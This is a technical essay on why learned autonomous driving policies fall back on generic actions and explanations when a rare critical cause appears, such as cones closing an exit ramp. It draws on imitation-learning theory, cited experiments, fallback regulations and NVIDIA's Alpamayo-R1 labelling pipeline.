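# Rare causal factors and generic fallback behaviour in learned autonomous driving policies

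## Learned driving policies, rare causes and the meaning of fallback

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Companies and laboratories train these models on large amounts of recorded driving, most of which is uneventful, with cars keeping their lanes, following other cars and stopping at red lights. Researchers call the rest the long tail, which consists of many kinds of driving events that are individually rare but together not negligible. In some of these events, the right response depends on a single feature of the scene that rarely appeared in training. The policy always produces a path, even in these cases, which raises the question of what that path is based on.

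Suppose a driverless car is on a motorway at night and its route leaves at the next exit. The overhead sign still shows the exit and the lane markings still lead into the ramp, but a row of traffic cones blocks the entrance, and a road crew has dug up the surface behind them. The car should stay on the motorway and take the following exit. Human drivers do this without much thought, but robotaxis sometimes fail to. The American company Waymo recalled cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

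### From camera images to a path

The older way to build a driverless car is the modular stack, a chain of separate programs. One program finds objects in the images and outputs, say, eight traffic cones at 60 metres. Another predicts where the other vehicles will go. A planner then searches for a path that satisfies rules and minimises penalties, many of which engineers wrote by hand. At the ramp, the stack needs something that connects a row of cones with a closed road. Without it, the planner has only eight small obstacles and perhaps a gap between two of them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of modular stacks to the hand-made interfaces between programs and to perception errors that grow as they pass down the chain.

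An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one network, or with several parts that engineers train together. It takes in images and outputs either waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at given moments, or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. Nothing in between has to represent "ramp closed" in a form that a person could read. If the car turns into the ramp, an engineer has little evidence of why beyond the path itself. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) argues that policies that go straight from vision to action, without language, offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning.

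A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and text and produces a path, often with written reasoning. Hu and colleagues write its general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input at one moment (images, the car's own speed and heading, an instruction such as "take the next exit"), F is a large model that processes images and language together, and H converts F's output into an action a.

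*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such system. An encoder cuts each camera image into small patches and compresses them into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes; an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model takes these tokens and the car's recent motion as one sequence. It then generates a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and the decision, followed by a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. At 100 km/h the path covers nearly 180 metres. The model predicts acceleration and curvature for each step, and a simple equation of vehicle motion turns these into positions. NVIDIA chose this over predicting positions directly because it found that sensor noise in raw positions disrupted the training.

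The trace comes before the path, so the path can depend on the trace, but the order does not guarantee that it does. Hu and colleagues also describe a looser arrangement, the dual-system VLA, in which the language model only issues guidance and a separate planner computes the path. In that arrangement, a sentence about cones has to pass through one more interface before it affects the steering.

### How engineers train and test a policy

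Training usually begins with imitation learning. Engineers record people driving, and an optimiser adjusts the network until its planned paths lie close to the ones people drove. The method is convenient because it needs no written definition of good driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists its weaknesses. Critical but rare events make up too little of the data. Small errors also compound, because they carry the car into positions that don't appear in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse. A policy may also learn to act on something that merely accompanies the real cause, an error known as causal confusion.

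Reinforcement learning usually comes second. The policy drives, normally in a simulator, a program scores each drive on things like collisions, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Xu and colleagues see this as a way to refine a policy that can already drive, partly because learning from scratch can take millions of interactions. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 in the same order. The benefit for the closed ramp depends on what the simulator contains, because a penalty for driving into a closed ramp never applies if no simulated ramp has cones across it.

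Tests come in two forms. In an open-loop test, engineers give the policy recorded data and compare its planned path with a reference, usually the path that the human driver took. A common score is average displacement error, the mean distance between matching points on the two paths. The plan does not affect the recording, which continues past the exit even if the plan turns into the ramp. When the recorded car is still 300 metres short of the ramp, a six-second plan does not reach the cones, so a policy that would later hit them scores as well as one that would not.

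In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, in simulation or on a track, so its actions change what the cameras record next. If the car turns into the ramp, it hits the cones and has to continue from there. Xu and colleagues describe the field's shift from offline scores towards closed-loop benchmarks.

### Critical causes, and three ways of being rare

Few of the things visible at the ramp matter to the decision. A critical cause is a feature of the scene whose removal would change what the vehicle ought to do. The cones are a critical cause because the car should leave the motorway as planned if they are removed. A lorry on the opposite carriageway is not, since removing it would leave the right action unchanged. Two versions of the scene that differ only in whether the cones are present form a counterfactual pair.

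*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal questions about driving scenes, formalises this removal test. It compares the car's state S (its speed, acceleration and change of heading) in the scene G with its state in the same scene with object X absent for the preceding two seconds. If S(G) ≠ S(G without X), the object is active. An object is dormant if it has no effect now but could acquire one through a single physically possible change within half a second. A distractor is visible but meets neither condition. In the paper's example, a car crosses a junction on a green light, which is active. A pedestrian waiting by the crossing is dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder is a distractor. At the ramp, a road worker standing at the very edge of the lane would be dormant.

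Their definition is based on what the car does, but a definition of critical causes has to be based on what it ought to do. The difference matters when a policy fails. If a policy takes the ramp with or without the cones, a purely behavioural test would correctly find that the cones have no causal role for that policy. The policy is faulty because the cones ought to change what it does.

A rare cause is a critical cause that appears seldom or never in the training data. Rarity alone is not enough. A hot-air balloon beside the motorway is rarer than a row of cones and ordinarily calls for no response, and Xu and colleagues likewise decline to equate long-tail scenes with valuable ones. A cause can be rare in different ways:

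- **An unfamiliar object.** The crew has closed the ramp with a type of barrier that appears nowhere in the training data. The policy may fail to pick it out as an obstacle at all.
- **A familiar object in an unfamiliar role.** The training data may hold thousands of cones, nearly all of them in lines beside a lane, where the right response is to drive along them. Across the mouth of a ramp, the same cones mean that the road is shut. A police officer's hand signal belongs here too, since a person near the road is a common sight and a person whose gesture overrides the traffic light is not. Such signals figured in a Waymo recall of November 2026, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported.
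- **An unfamiliar combination.** Cones, darkness, an exit ramp and an instruction to leave the motorway are each ordinary. Suppose that cones appear in one recorded clip in 100, exit ramps in one in 50 and night driving in one in five. If the three were independent, one clip in 25,000 would contain them all. They are not quite independent, because road crews often work at night, but a row that spans the whole ramp under a sign still showing the exit makes the scene rarer again.

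A better object detector helps repair a policy that fails on the strange barrier, but it does little for one that fails on cones in a new role, because the detector may already find the cones perfectly well. Counting the cones in a dataset also doesn't show how often they closed a road.

### Learned fallback and engineered fallback

When a policy meets a rare cause, it may still produce its ordinary output. A generic action is the manoeuvre the policy would make if the critical cause were absent, which at the ramp is typically taking the exit. A generic explanation is a stated reason that would fit many ordinary scenes and leaves out the critical cause, such as "the road ahead is clear". A reader can identify a generic explanation by checking whether the trace would fit the scene equally well without the cones.

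NVIDIA's researchers found generic wording in existing driving datasets, such as advice to be cautious or reasons like sunny weather and wide roads. They also reproduce a label in which construction cones and a digger ahead are the reason for keeping speed and going straight. This label is not generic in the plain sense, because it mentions the cones, but a trace has to do more than that to name the cause. It has to connect the cones with the closure and the closure with the decision.

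A learned fallback is a generic explanation or action that the model produces by default, though nobody designed it. An engineered fallback is a response designed in advance for trouble, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a remote worker for help. Industry documents use "fallback" to mean the engineered kind. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the levels of automation, defines fallback as a response to a system failure that prevents reliable driving or to the car leaving its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

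The response may end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car, which drives itself within its domain and cannot count on a person to take over, must be able to reach that state alone. The appropriate state depends on the place and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder of a highway, while a slow urban shuttle with damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) halts at once. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for United Nations rules that allows a car to stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, or leave the highway before stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets a remote operator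 confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car stands still, but does not let the operator drive the car.

The engineered fallback has to be triggered, and the closed ramp may not trigger it, because every camera works and the car is on the kind of motorway it was designed for. Unless some part of the system detects the closure, or measures that the scene is far from its training data, the fallback never starts and the policy keeps producing paths. The European regulation distinguishes this kind of failure from a malfunction. Its definitions place hazards from malfunctions under functional safety, and a missed detection with no faulty part under operational safety. Even if the fallback is triggered, it may do more than the scene requires, since the right response to the cones is to drive on to the next exit, and a car that stops in a live motorway lane creates a new danger.

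### Four outcomes at the ramp

A VLA's trace and its path can succeed or fail separately, which gives four outcomes. "Safe" here means the path avoids the hazard, whatever the reason.

| | Action safe | Action unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause named** | The trace reads "cones close the exit ramp, continue to the next exit". The path stays on the motorway. | The trace is the same. The path bends into the ramp and through the cones. |
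| **Cause not named** | The trace reads "road clear, keeping a safe distance from the car ahead". The path stays on the motorway behind that car. | The trace reads "taking the exit to follow the route". The path runs through the cones. |

Only the columns apply to an end-to-end policy without text. A closed-loop test that includes a closed ramp can at least reveal both unsafe outcomes. The lower left cell is harder to deal with because two quite different policies can fall into it.

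In one policy, the cones shape the path but the trace omits them. This reporting fault matters to an engineer who relies on traces to monitor the car, but the car itself responds to the right thing. The other policy follows the car in front, whose driver saw the cones and stayed on the motorway. The cones contributed nothing to the policy's own decision, so its action is generic, and it is safe because of the traffic.

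The car-following policy and the policy that responds to cones score alike on ordinary metrics. Both stay close to the human driver's path, so both have low average displacement error, and neither hits anything, so their collision rates match. As Chembu and colleagues observe, such measures do not depend on the reasoning behind a trajectory. Suppose a test set has 20 closed ramps, and in 19 of them another car leads the way past the exit. The car-following policy passes those 19 scenes, and the policy that responds to cones passes all 20. Without the one scene with an empty road, their scores would be identical.

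Two edits to the scene would distinguish a policy that responds to the cones from one that follows the leading car. With only the cones deleted, the cone-responding policy takes the exit, while the car-following policy still drives past it. With only the leading car deleted, the cone-responding policy stays on the motorway, while the car-following policy drives into the roadworks. A recorded drive contains only the scene that occurred, so someone has to build both edited versions.

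## Why training neglects a rare cause, in theory

Recorded training data contains far more open exit ramps than closed ones, and imitation learning trains a policy to match human drivers on average across all the clips. Simple arithmetic and experiments, mostly from 2019 to 2021 and on fairly small networks, suggest that such a policy will treat a closed ramp as an open one. The case for this is good but has gaps, and large pretrained models have widened one of them.

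### A small share of the average

Suppose a policy assigns a probability to each manoeuvre the driver might make. A common training objective is log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the manoeuvre the driver actually made. The loss is about 0.1 nats for a probability of 90% and 8 nats for a probability of one in 3,000.

Now suppose that cones close a ramp in one training clip in 100,000, and that a policy that ignores them has 8 nats of extra loss on each such clip. Ignoring the cones adds 8 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00008 nats to the average loss. Slightly better lane keeping that lowers the loss by 0.01 nats on almost every clip reduces the average by about 125 times as much. Cones would have to close a ramp in about one clip in 800 to affect the average loss equally.

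Training may still teach the policy to respond to the cones. The average loss includes the clips with cones, so the policy that minimises it keeps its lane well and also responds to cones, and a large network may have room for both. But the optimiser tends to make the large reductions in loss first, and engineers may stop training before it makes the small ones. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, stopped training once the error kept rising on a validation set of two hours' driving, which is equivalent to 360 clips of 20 seconds. If a cause occurs in one clip in 100,000, more than 99 in 100 sets of that size would contain no example of it, and the error on those sets would not show whether the policy had learned it.

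Collecting more data of the same kind supplies more examples of a rare cause but doesn't change its share of the data. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested them on NoCrash, a benchmark that fails an episode at the first substantial collision. Most of the best results came from only 10 hours of data, especially in dense traffic and in unfamiliar towns or weather. Their explanation is that the data grew more slowly in variety than in size. They also noticed that the policy reacted better to cars of more common models and colours. This comes close to showing a direct effect of frequency, but they report it in passing and without figures, and all the training data came from one small simulated town.

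### When the ordinary reading is the best guess

Even a policy that has learned what a rare cause looks like can correctly rate it as improbable. Suppose a police officer stops traffic at one green light in 100,000. The camera shows a blurred figure at the kerb with one arm up, an image 1,000 times more likely when an officer is stopping traffic than when someone is hailing a taxi or waving to a friend. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, giving 1/100,000 × 1,000 = 1/100. These odds correspond to a probability of 1 in 101, or just under 1%, that an officer is stopping traffic.

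"The light is green, proceed" remains the best guess, and it is true 100 times in 101, but whether to drive on also depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let c be the harm from a needless stop and H the harm from missing an officer. Stopping has the lower expected harm when H × 1/101 is greater than c × 100/101, that is, when H is more than 100 times c. A needless stop causes a few seconds' delay and some risk from the car behind, while driving into crossing traffic can kill people. A policy can therefore have the probabilities right, give the most likely explanation and still do the wrong thing.

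A plain imitation objective contains neither c nor H. They affect the policy only through the recorded drivers, who do weigh such consequences. If those drivers had seen only what the camera recorded, they would have slowed down for blurred figures, and the policy could have learned to do the same. But drivers often know more than the camera records. Here the driver made out the uniform, so the data show a firm stop in one case and no change in speed in the other hundred. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) develops a general theory of such gaps in knowledge. Its target for an imitator who lacks the expert's information is the expert's average action, given everything the imitator has observed.

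### Averaging between two right answers

Averaging the possible actions works badly when they are far apart. Suppose a sharper image raises the probability that the officer is there to 10%. Stopping is then right with probability 10%, and continuing at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with probability 90%. If engineers train the policy on squared error, the best single speed v minimises 0.1 × v² + 0.9 × (v − 15)². This is the mean, 13.5 m/s, which is far too fast if the officer is there and needlessly slow if not. With the 1% probability from the blurred image, the mean is 14.85 m/s, which a passenger could not distinguish from 15 m/s.

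Training with absolute error makes the policy predict the median instead. Codevilla and colleagues preferred this loss because earlier work had found that it tracks driving performance better. The policy then drives at exactly 15 m/s until the probability of a stop passes one half, so any lower probability has no effect on its speed.

A policy that outputs a full probability distribution can avoid this, since it can assign 10% to stopping and 90% to continuing. But the car can follow only one path. If the software picks the most likely path, the car takes the generic action and continues. If it samples a path from the distribution, the car stops for the officer one time in ten.

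### The curse of rarity

At each step, an optimiser draws a small batch of clips rather than using the whole dataset. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the network's parameters would alter the loss on that batch fastest. Codevilla and colleagues used batches of 120. With batches of that size, a clip with a frequency of one in 100,000 appears in about one batch in 830, and all the adjustments in between come from other clips.

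Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, state this difficulty as a theorem. They divide the data into normal events and rare safety-critical events, and assume that the gradients from normal events cancel out on average, so only the critical events contribute to the average gradient. They compare the usual gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every normal event to zero. Both estimates are correct on average, but the variance of the usual one is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the share of critical events. If one event in 100,000 is critical, the variance is at least 100,000 times as large.

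Liu and Feng describe this variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, r = −log₁₀ p. If an event is half as common, the ratio only doubles.

The factor also depends on the assumption that the size of a gradient is unrelated to whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng defend this for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. But at that stage the network is still learning to keep its lane from ordinary clips, so the gradients from those clips don't cancel. Later they come closer to cancelling, but by then the clips that the policy gets wrong tend to produce larger gradients, which shrinks the ratio. Liu and Feng say that the conditions mainly simplify the analysis and need not hold strictly. The direction of the result is convincing, but the factor of 100,000 is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.

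Their critical events differ somewhat from rare causes. An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explains that the critical set can't consist of crashes alone, because training also needs near misses. A ramp that a driver passes calmly because of the cones is neither a crash nor a near miss, so a filter for dangerous moments would probably discard it. Liu and Feng's 2024 paper adds that safer cars make the problem harder, since they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

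### Substitutes that nearly always work

A policy that suffers from causal confusion can still match the driver's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the policy without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other never starts to brake, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only after braking.

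In ordinary supervised learning, such a substitute does little harm as long as the test data resemble the training data. Driving does not meet that condition, because the policy's own actions determine its next inputs.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies came close to zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed altogether. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower validation loss but a worse score.

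They reprint a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it collided about twice as often (6.5 against 3.4 on the study's measure, with a wide spread around both).

When a cause is rare, training barely penalises such substitutes. The leading car that a policy follows past the closed ramp is a good guide in nearly every clip, and the few clips in which it misleads add almost nothing to the average loss. Rarity also hampers the remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose. They train a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, and then run it in the environment, or ask an expert, to find out which subset works. Tens of trial runs were enough in the two control tasks. But the number in the corner of a game screen misleads a policy at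 every step, whereas cones matter only in trial runs that include a closed ramp.

In almost any recording, the driver's own previous action can serve as a substitute. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and moves off on green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action mispredicts the recording only once, when the car starts to move. In a minute of driving with ten actions a second, that is one error in 600, but when the policy itself drives, the car never moves off. Rare causes, too, often act at a single moment. A driver who sees the officer goes from cruising to braking once, and copying the previous action is correct before and after.

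Wen and colleagues tested whether imitating policies copy their own past actions in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once for the expert and once for the imitator. The imitator was easier to predict in all six tasks, and in one the prediction error was an eighth of the expert's. More predictable imitators tended to perform worse, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

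Codevilla and colleagues had found the same fault in driving and named it the inertia problem. Their policies stopped at lights and in traffic and then did not start again. With more training data, a larger share of episodes failed this way. They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free road ahead, but some cars still failed to restart.

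Later work tried to select or balance the inputs. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) hid whole objects at random during training so that a policy could not depend on any single one. Over 27 Atari games with the previous action on screen, this raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) pointed out that inertia and collisions trade off, since a policy that accelerates more readily also hits more cars. Their model compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed. Only two variables met this test. The model cut inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

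That is a good result for ordinary traffic, but the selection rule may fail for the closed ramp. A variable that matters in one clip in 100,000 barely improves speed predictions on average, so a statistical test is likely to discard it along with the real distractions.

### How one error leads to others

The mistakes described so far concern a single decision, but *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows why a sequence of decisions can go much worse. Suppose a policy errs on a fraction ε of the steps along the route an expert would take. If each error left the car in a familiar situation, a drive of T steps would contain about Tε errors. But one early error may lead the car into unfamiliar situations and make every later step wrong too, so the bound grows with T²ε. For one error in 10,000 steps and a drive of 50 steps, the expected number of errors rises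 from 0.005 to as much as 0.25.

The quadratic figure is a worst case. Many driving errors correct themselves. For example, a car that drifts slightly in its lane usually drifts back. Missing a rare cause is closer to the worst case, because the training data include neither the closed ramp nor anyone backing out of one.

*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes this combination in a vehicle trained on recorded driving. On later days, the vehicle could not adequately avoid obstacles of different kinds or in different places, and it had learned no recovery behaviour. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over repeated episodes of interaction. In DAgger, the best-known successor to their method, an expert specifies what to do in the states that the policy itself reaches. The policy learns to recover from errors it makes during training,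 but it learns about closed ramps only if it encounters one.

### Knowledge from outside the driving data

The calculations above count only driving clips. A vision-language-action model typically starts from a network trained on huge amounts of text and images from the web, where traffic police and closed roads are not rare. This is the strongest objection to the argument from frequency. Suppose pretraining lets the network recognise the uniform and the gesture so well that the image becomes a million times more likely under "officer stopping traffic" than otherwise. With no extra driving clips, the odds go from 100 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%.

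Liu and Feng list this among their possible remedies. They note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and suggest that language and vision-language models could supply the reasoning missing from task data. They leave open the problem of these models inventing content.

A model that recognises an officer with a raised arm must also connect that sight with braking. Training on driving clips reinforces the connection only in the few clips that contain an officer, for the same 0.00008-nat reduction in loss. The model might carry the connection over from what it learned on the web, and labels that tie each manoeuvre to a reason, such as NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels, are meant to strengthen it. Experiments are needed to determine how well this works.

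In an older study, Codevilla and colleagues started some policies from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained each version 12 times with different random seeds. Pretraining cut their measure of variation in success from 23% to 4% in an empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. ImageNet teaches a network to tell objects apart and contains no text about what a police officer's gesture means, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

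### Changing what training rewards

Engineers can also give the rare clips more weight in training. If they multiply the loss on clips with an officer by 100, a well-fitted policy behaves as though officers were 100 times more common, and the odds that the blurred image shows an officer go from 1/100 to even. This has the same effect as treating a missed officer as 100 times as bad as a needless stop. It also causes more needless stops, which may be an acceptable tradeoff.

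*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a policy that, in part, chooses between the current lane and the lanes to its left and right. The researchers weighted each choice by the inverse of its frequency, about 1 for the current lane, 32 for the left and 27 for the right. The share of leftward choices that the policy identified correctly rose from 63% to 73%, and of rightward choices from 80% to 90%, while accuracy on the current lane fell by about one percentage point.

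Those weights imply that a leftward choice makes up about 3% of the data, roughly 3,000 times as much as the officer at the green light. Fully balancing a cause that occurs once in 100,000 clips would need a weight near 100,000, and one wrongly labelled clip would then outweigh a whole day of ordinary driving. According to Liu and Feng, existing rebalancing methods can handle imbalance ratios of up to about 1,000, but the ratio in safety-critical perception is more than a million. Reweighting also requires someone to know which clips contain the cause.

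Gaze supervision does not need such a list. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they drove in a simulator or played Atari games. During training, a second loss term pushes the network's activity towards those parts of the image. This suits rare causes because a driver who glances at the cones marks them as important even if they appear in only one clip.

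The supporting proof assumes that irrelevant features never affect where the expert looks, and that the policy's internal representation can be recovered from the gaze alone. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted and that the second condition fails in practice. They tested the method in CARLA on ten tasks chosen for their potential to cause causal confusion, with 20 demonstrations of each. The method improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. They also state that it was not designed for the copycat problem, which arises over time rather than across the image. Gaze can show the network where to look, but not that cones across a ramp mean something different from cones along a lane.

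Huang and colleagues go further and replace much of the imitation target. Their method, perception-guided self-supervision, trains the policy to plan paths along the lane centrelines that its own perception module detects, and penalises paths that would overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. It uses human driving mainly to choose the target lane and to supply a target path where no centreline is available. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, its success rate was 48.6%, compared with 15.0% for VAD-Base, the older policy on which they modelled their design.

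In one of their comparisons, a version trained without any loss for deviating from the human path strayed much further from it than pure imitation did, with an average error of 2.89 against 0.87. Yet it succeeded in 33% of merging and overtaking scenes, against 15% for pure imitation. Matching human paths is evidently different from responding to what matters on the road. Explicit training on lanes and collisions would improve driving in any case, so the result does not establish Huang and colleagues' claim that the method cured causal confusion. They did not remove individual causes from a scene to see whether the policy's behaviour changed.

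In two of the failures that Huang and colleagues report, the car did not avoid a parked vehicle with an open door, and it did not yield to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. They attribute both to the perception module, which treats the vehicle with the open door like any other static obstacle and has no separate category for emergency vehicles. If they are right, supervision from perception can teach a response only to causes that the perception module already distinguishes.

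Reinforcement learning puts c and H directly into the objective. An engineer can make the penalty for ignoring an officer 10,000 times the penalty for a needless stop, so that a 1% chance that an officer is present is enough to justify braking. The policy still has to encounter officers during training, and its gradients have the same noise. Liu and Feng's earlier method, dense deep reinforcement learning, reduces this noise by learning from safety-critical moments. They developed it to train simulated traffic to challenge a car in safety tests, not to train the car itself to drive. Rare-event simulation can also make dangerous scenes more frequent.

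### What theory predicts and what it leaves open

If two causes are equally visible and equally familiar from pretraining, theory predicts that the policy will respond more generically to the one with fewer training clips. Failures should be worst where a common feature, such as a leading car, gives the right answer almost every time. Weak evidence of a hazard should produce slight slowing or none, depending on the training objective. Average validation loss should not reveal any of these effects. The same argument applies to reasoning traces, because language models are usually trained with log-loss too, and "the road ahead is clear" fits far more clips than a sentence about cones.

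Theory does not give the frequency below which training neglects a cause. That threshold depends on how much the network has already learned, how closely the rare cause resembles more common ones, and how the objective weights a missed hazard. None of the experiments described above varied the number of clips containing one named cause and then measured how often the policy fell back on the generic action.

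Such an experiment could train copies of one policy on ten million clips each, of which 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 show a closed ramp, and test every copy on counterfactual pairs with and without the cones. Running the series with and without web pretraining would show how many driving clips the pretraining replaces.

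## How labels and data shape the causes a model states

When a clip shows a driver passing a closed ramp, a policy can learn to stay on the motorway from the recorded path alone. It can learn from the clip to name the closure only if a person or another model mentioned it in the clip's text label. A cause that is fairly common on the road can therefore be rare in the labels.

### Labels that fit any scene

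The generic wording that NVIDIA's researchers found in earlier datasets can leave even the action unclear. One label contains advice to follow the instructions of a construction worker at the roadside, but not the instruction itself or the manoeuvre. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports labels that cite events from after the decision, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. A model trained on such labels learns to state causes for which its camera images contain no evidence. NVIDIA calls this fault causal confusion, a wider use of the term than in imitation learning.

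Vague labels produce generic explanations even when the cause is common and easy to see. Suppose 1,000 training clips show a closed ramp, with 600 labelled "keep a safe distance from other vehicles" and 400 labelled "cones close the exit". A model trained with log-loss does best by giving these sentences probabilities of 60% and 40%, however clearly it detects the cones. Software that prints the most likely sentence will then print the generic one every time, and adding clips with the same mix of labels would not change that. Specific sentences also vary more in wording, which would split the 40% among many versions.

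### How NVIDIA builds a label

To write its Chain of Causation labels, NVIDIA starts with 20-second clips. It uses hand-written rules to select clips that match one of 16 scenarios, and balances the number of clips across scenarios. Eleven of the scenarios are reactions, such as stopping for the car ahead, yielding to a pedestrian or getting round construction objects. In the other five, such as waiting for a gap before a lane change, the driver has to assess the scene but need not respond at once.

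The next step is to choose a keyframe, the moment of decision. For a reaction, the keyframe usually falls half a second before the car begins to change its speed or direction. The two seconds before the keyframe count as history and the six seconds after it as the future.

A human annotator first watches the history part of the clip and lists the critical components, meaning anything that might affect the decision. NVIDIA suggests categories such as traffic lights, lane markings, construction and emergency vehicles, and annotators can add others. The annotator then watches the future part, discards the clip if the driver did something illegal or unsafe, and otherwise picks the decision from a closed list. There are seven choices for speed, including yielding and following the car ahead, and eight for sideways movement, including lane keeping and pulling over. Finally, the annotator writes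 a sentence that links the decision to components from the first list. A second annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them.

People produce or verify only about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, software places a keyframe wherever the car's motion changes type, for example from steady speed to gentle braking. A large model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 then writes the label in place of a human annotator, using video at two frames per second and the car's recorded path.

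NVIDIA checked the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. Since the score cannot exceed 100%, the free-form labels must have scored below 43%. GPT-5's judgments agreed with human ones 92% of the time, which is reassuring for common scenes. But GPT-5 also produced the labels, so a cause it tends to overlook could be left out of the labels and missed in the check.

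### Causes that drop out of the labels

The open list allows any cause, but annotators can only record one for clips selected for labelling. If a driver passes the closed ramp at a steady speed without leaving the lane, the car's motion never changes type, so the automatic procedure finds no keyframe. The construction scenario does not apply either, because it requires the car to slow, shift sideways or change lane. The clip may therefore never receive a label, even though the driver responds correctly to the cones. If it does, the closed list offers "lane keeping" and a steady speed, the same entries as for a drive past an open exit.

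The two-second history excludes other causes. At 100 km/h it covers 56 metres, so it misses a sign that announced the closure half a kilometre earlier. NVIDIA's checklist also instructs annotators to prefer the immediate cause to background conditions. In its example, a driver further back in a queue stops because of the stopped car ahead, and the red light is background. If a police officer holds up eight cars, annotators following this rule would name the officer as the cause for the first car and the car in front for the other seven. This fairly describes what each driver reacts to, but it leaves one label that mentions an officer instead of eight.

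The annotator or the labelling model may miss the cause of a decision. The checklist requires each decision to refer to at least one component or be marked "unobserved", but in traffic there is usually another component to cite, so a label that attributes the decision to the leading car passes. A reviewer may still notice that a necessary condition is missing. If the reviewer doesn't, the recorded path contains the driver's response to the cones while the text attributes it to something else, and the model learns to pair a correct manoeuvre with the wrong explanation.

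Reinforcement learning can reinforce the omission. NVIDIA has another model score each reasoning trace from 0 to 5 on how well it matches the label, and uses that score as a reward. If the label leaves out the officer, a trace that correctly mentions the officer may receive a lower score.

A model trained on sound, improved labels can still give generic explanations. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a model trained on Chain of Causation labels approached a construction site. Its most likely reasoning trace described following a red car on a wet road, with no reaction to any obstacle, and described the scene as straightforward. After reinforcement learning, the model's explanation mentioned the construction area and gave avoiding the barriers as the reason for moving right. This is one selected example, but NVIDIA also lists memorised reasoning patterns as a general limit of training on labels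 alone.

### What the labels did for planning

NVIDIA ran all the tests of Alpamayo-R1 itself, on its own recordings and in its own simulator. In the most informative comparison, it fine-tuned three versions of a half-billion-parameter model on the same clips and changed only what each version learned to write before the path. Each version proposed six paths and was scored on the average error, over six seconds, of the path closest to the human driver's.

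| What the model writes first | Error on held-out clips | Error on hard clips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Short manoeuvre terms, such as "gentle decelerate" | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| A Chain of Causation trace | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

The fall from 0.994 to 0.868 metres is the "up to 12%" improvement that NVIDIA reports. About half of it also appears with the manoeuvre terms, which contain no causes. The rest may well come from the causes, although a full sentence also gives the model more text to compute with before it plans. Scoring only the best of six paths is also generous, because a model that proposed five paths into the closed ramp and one past it would do well.

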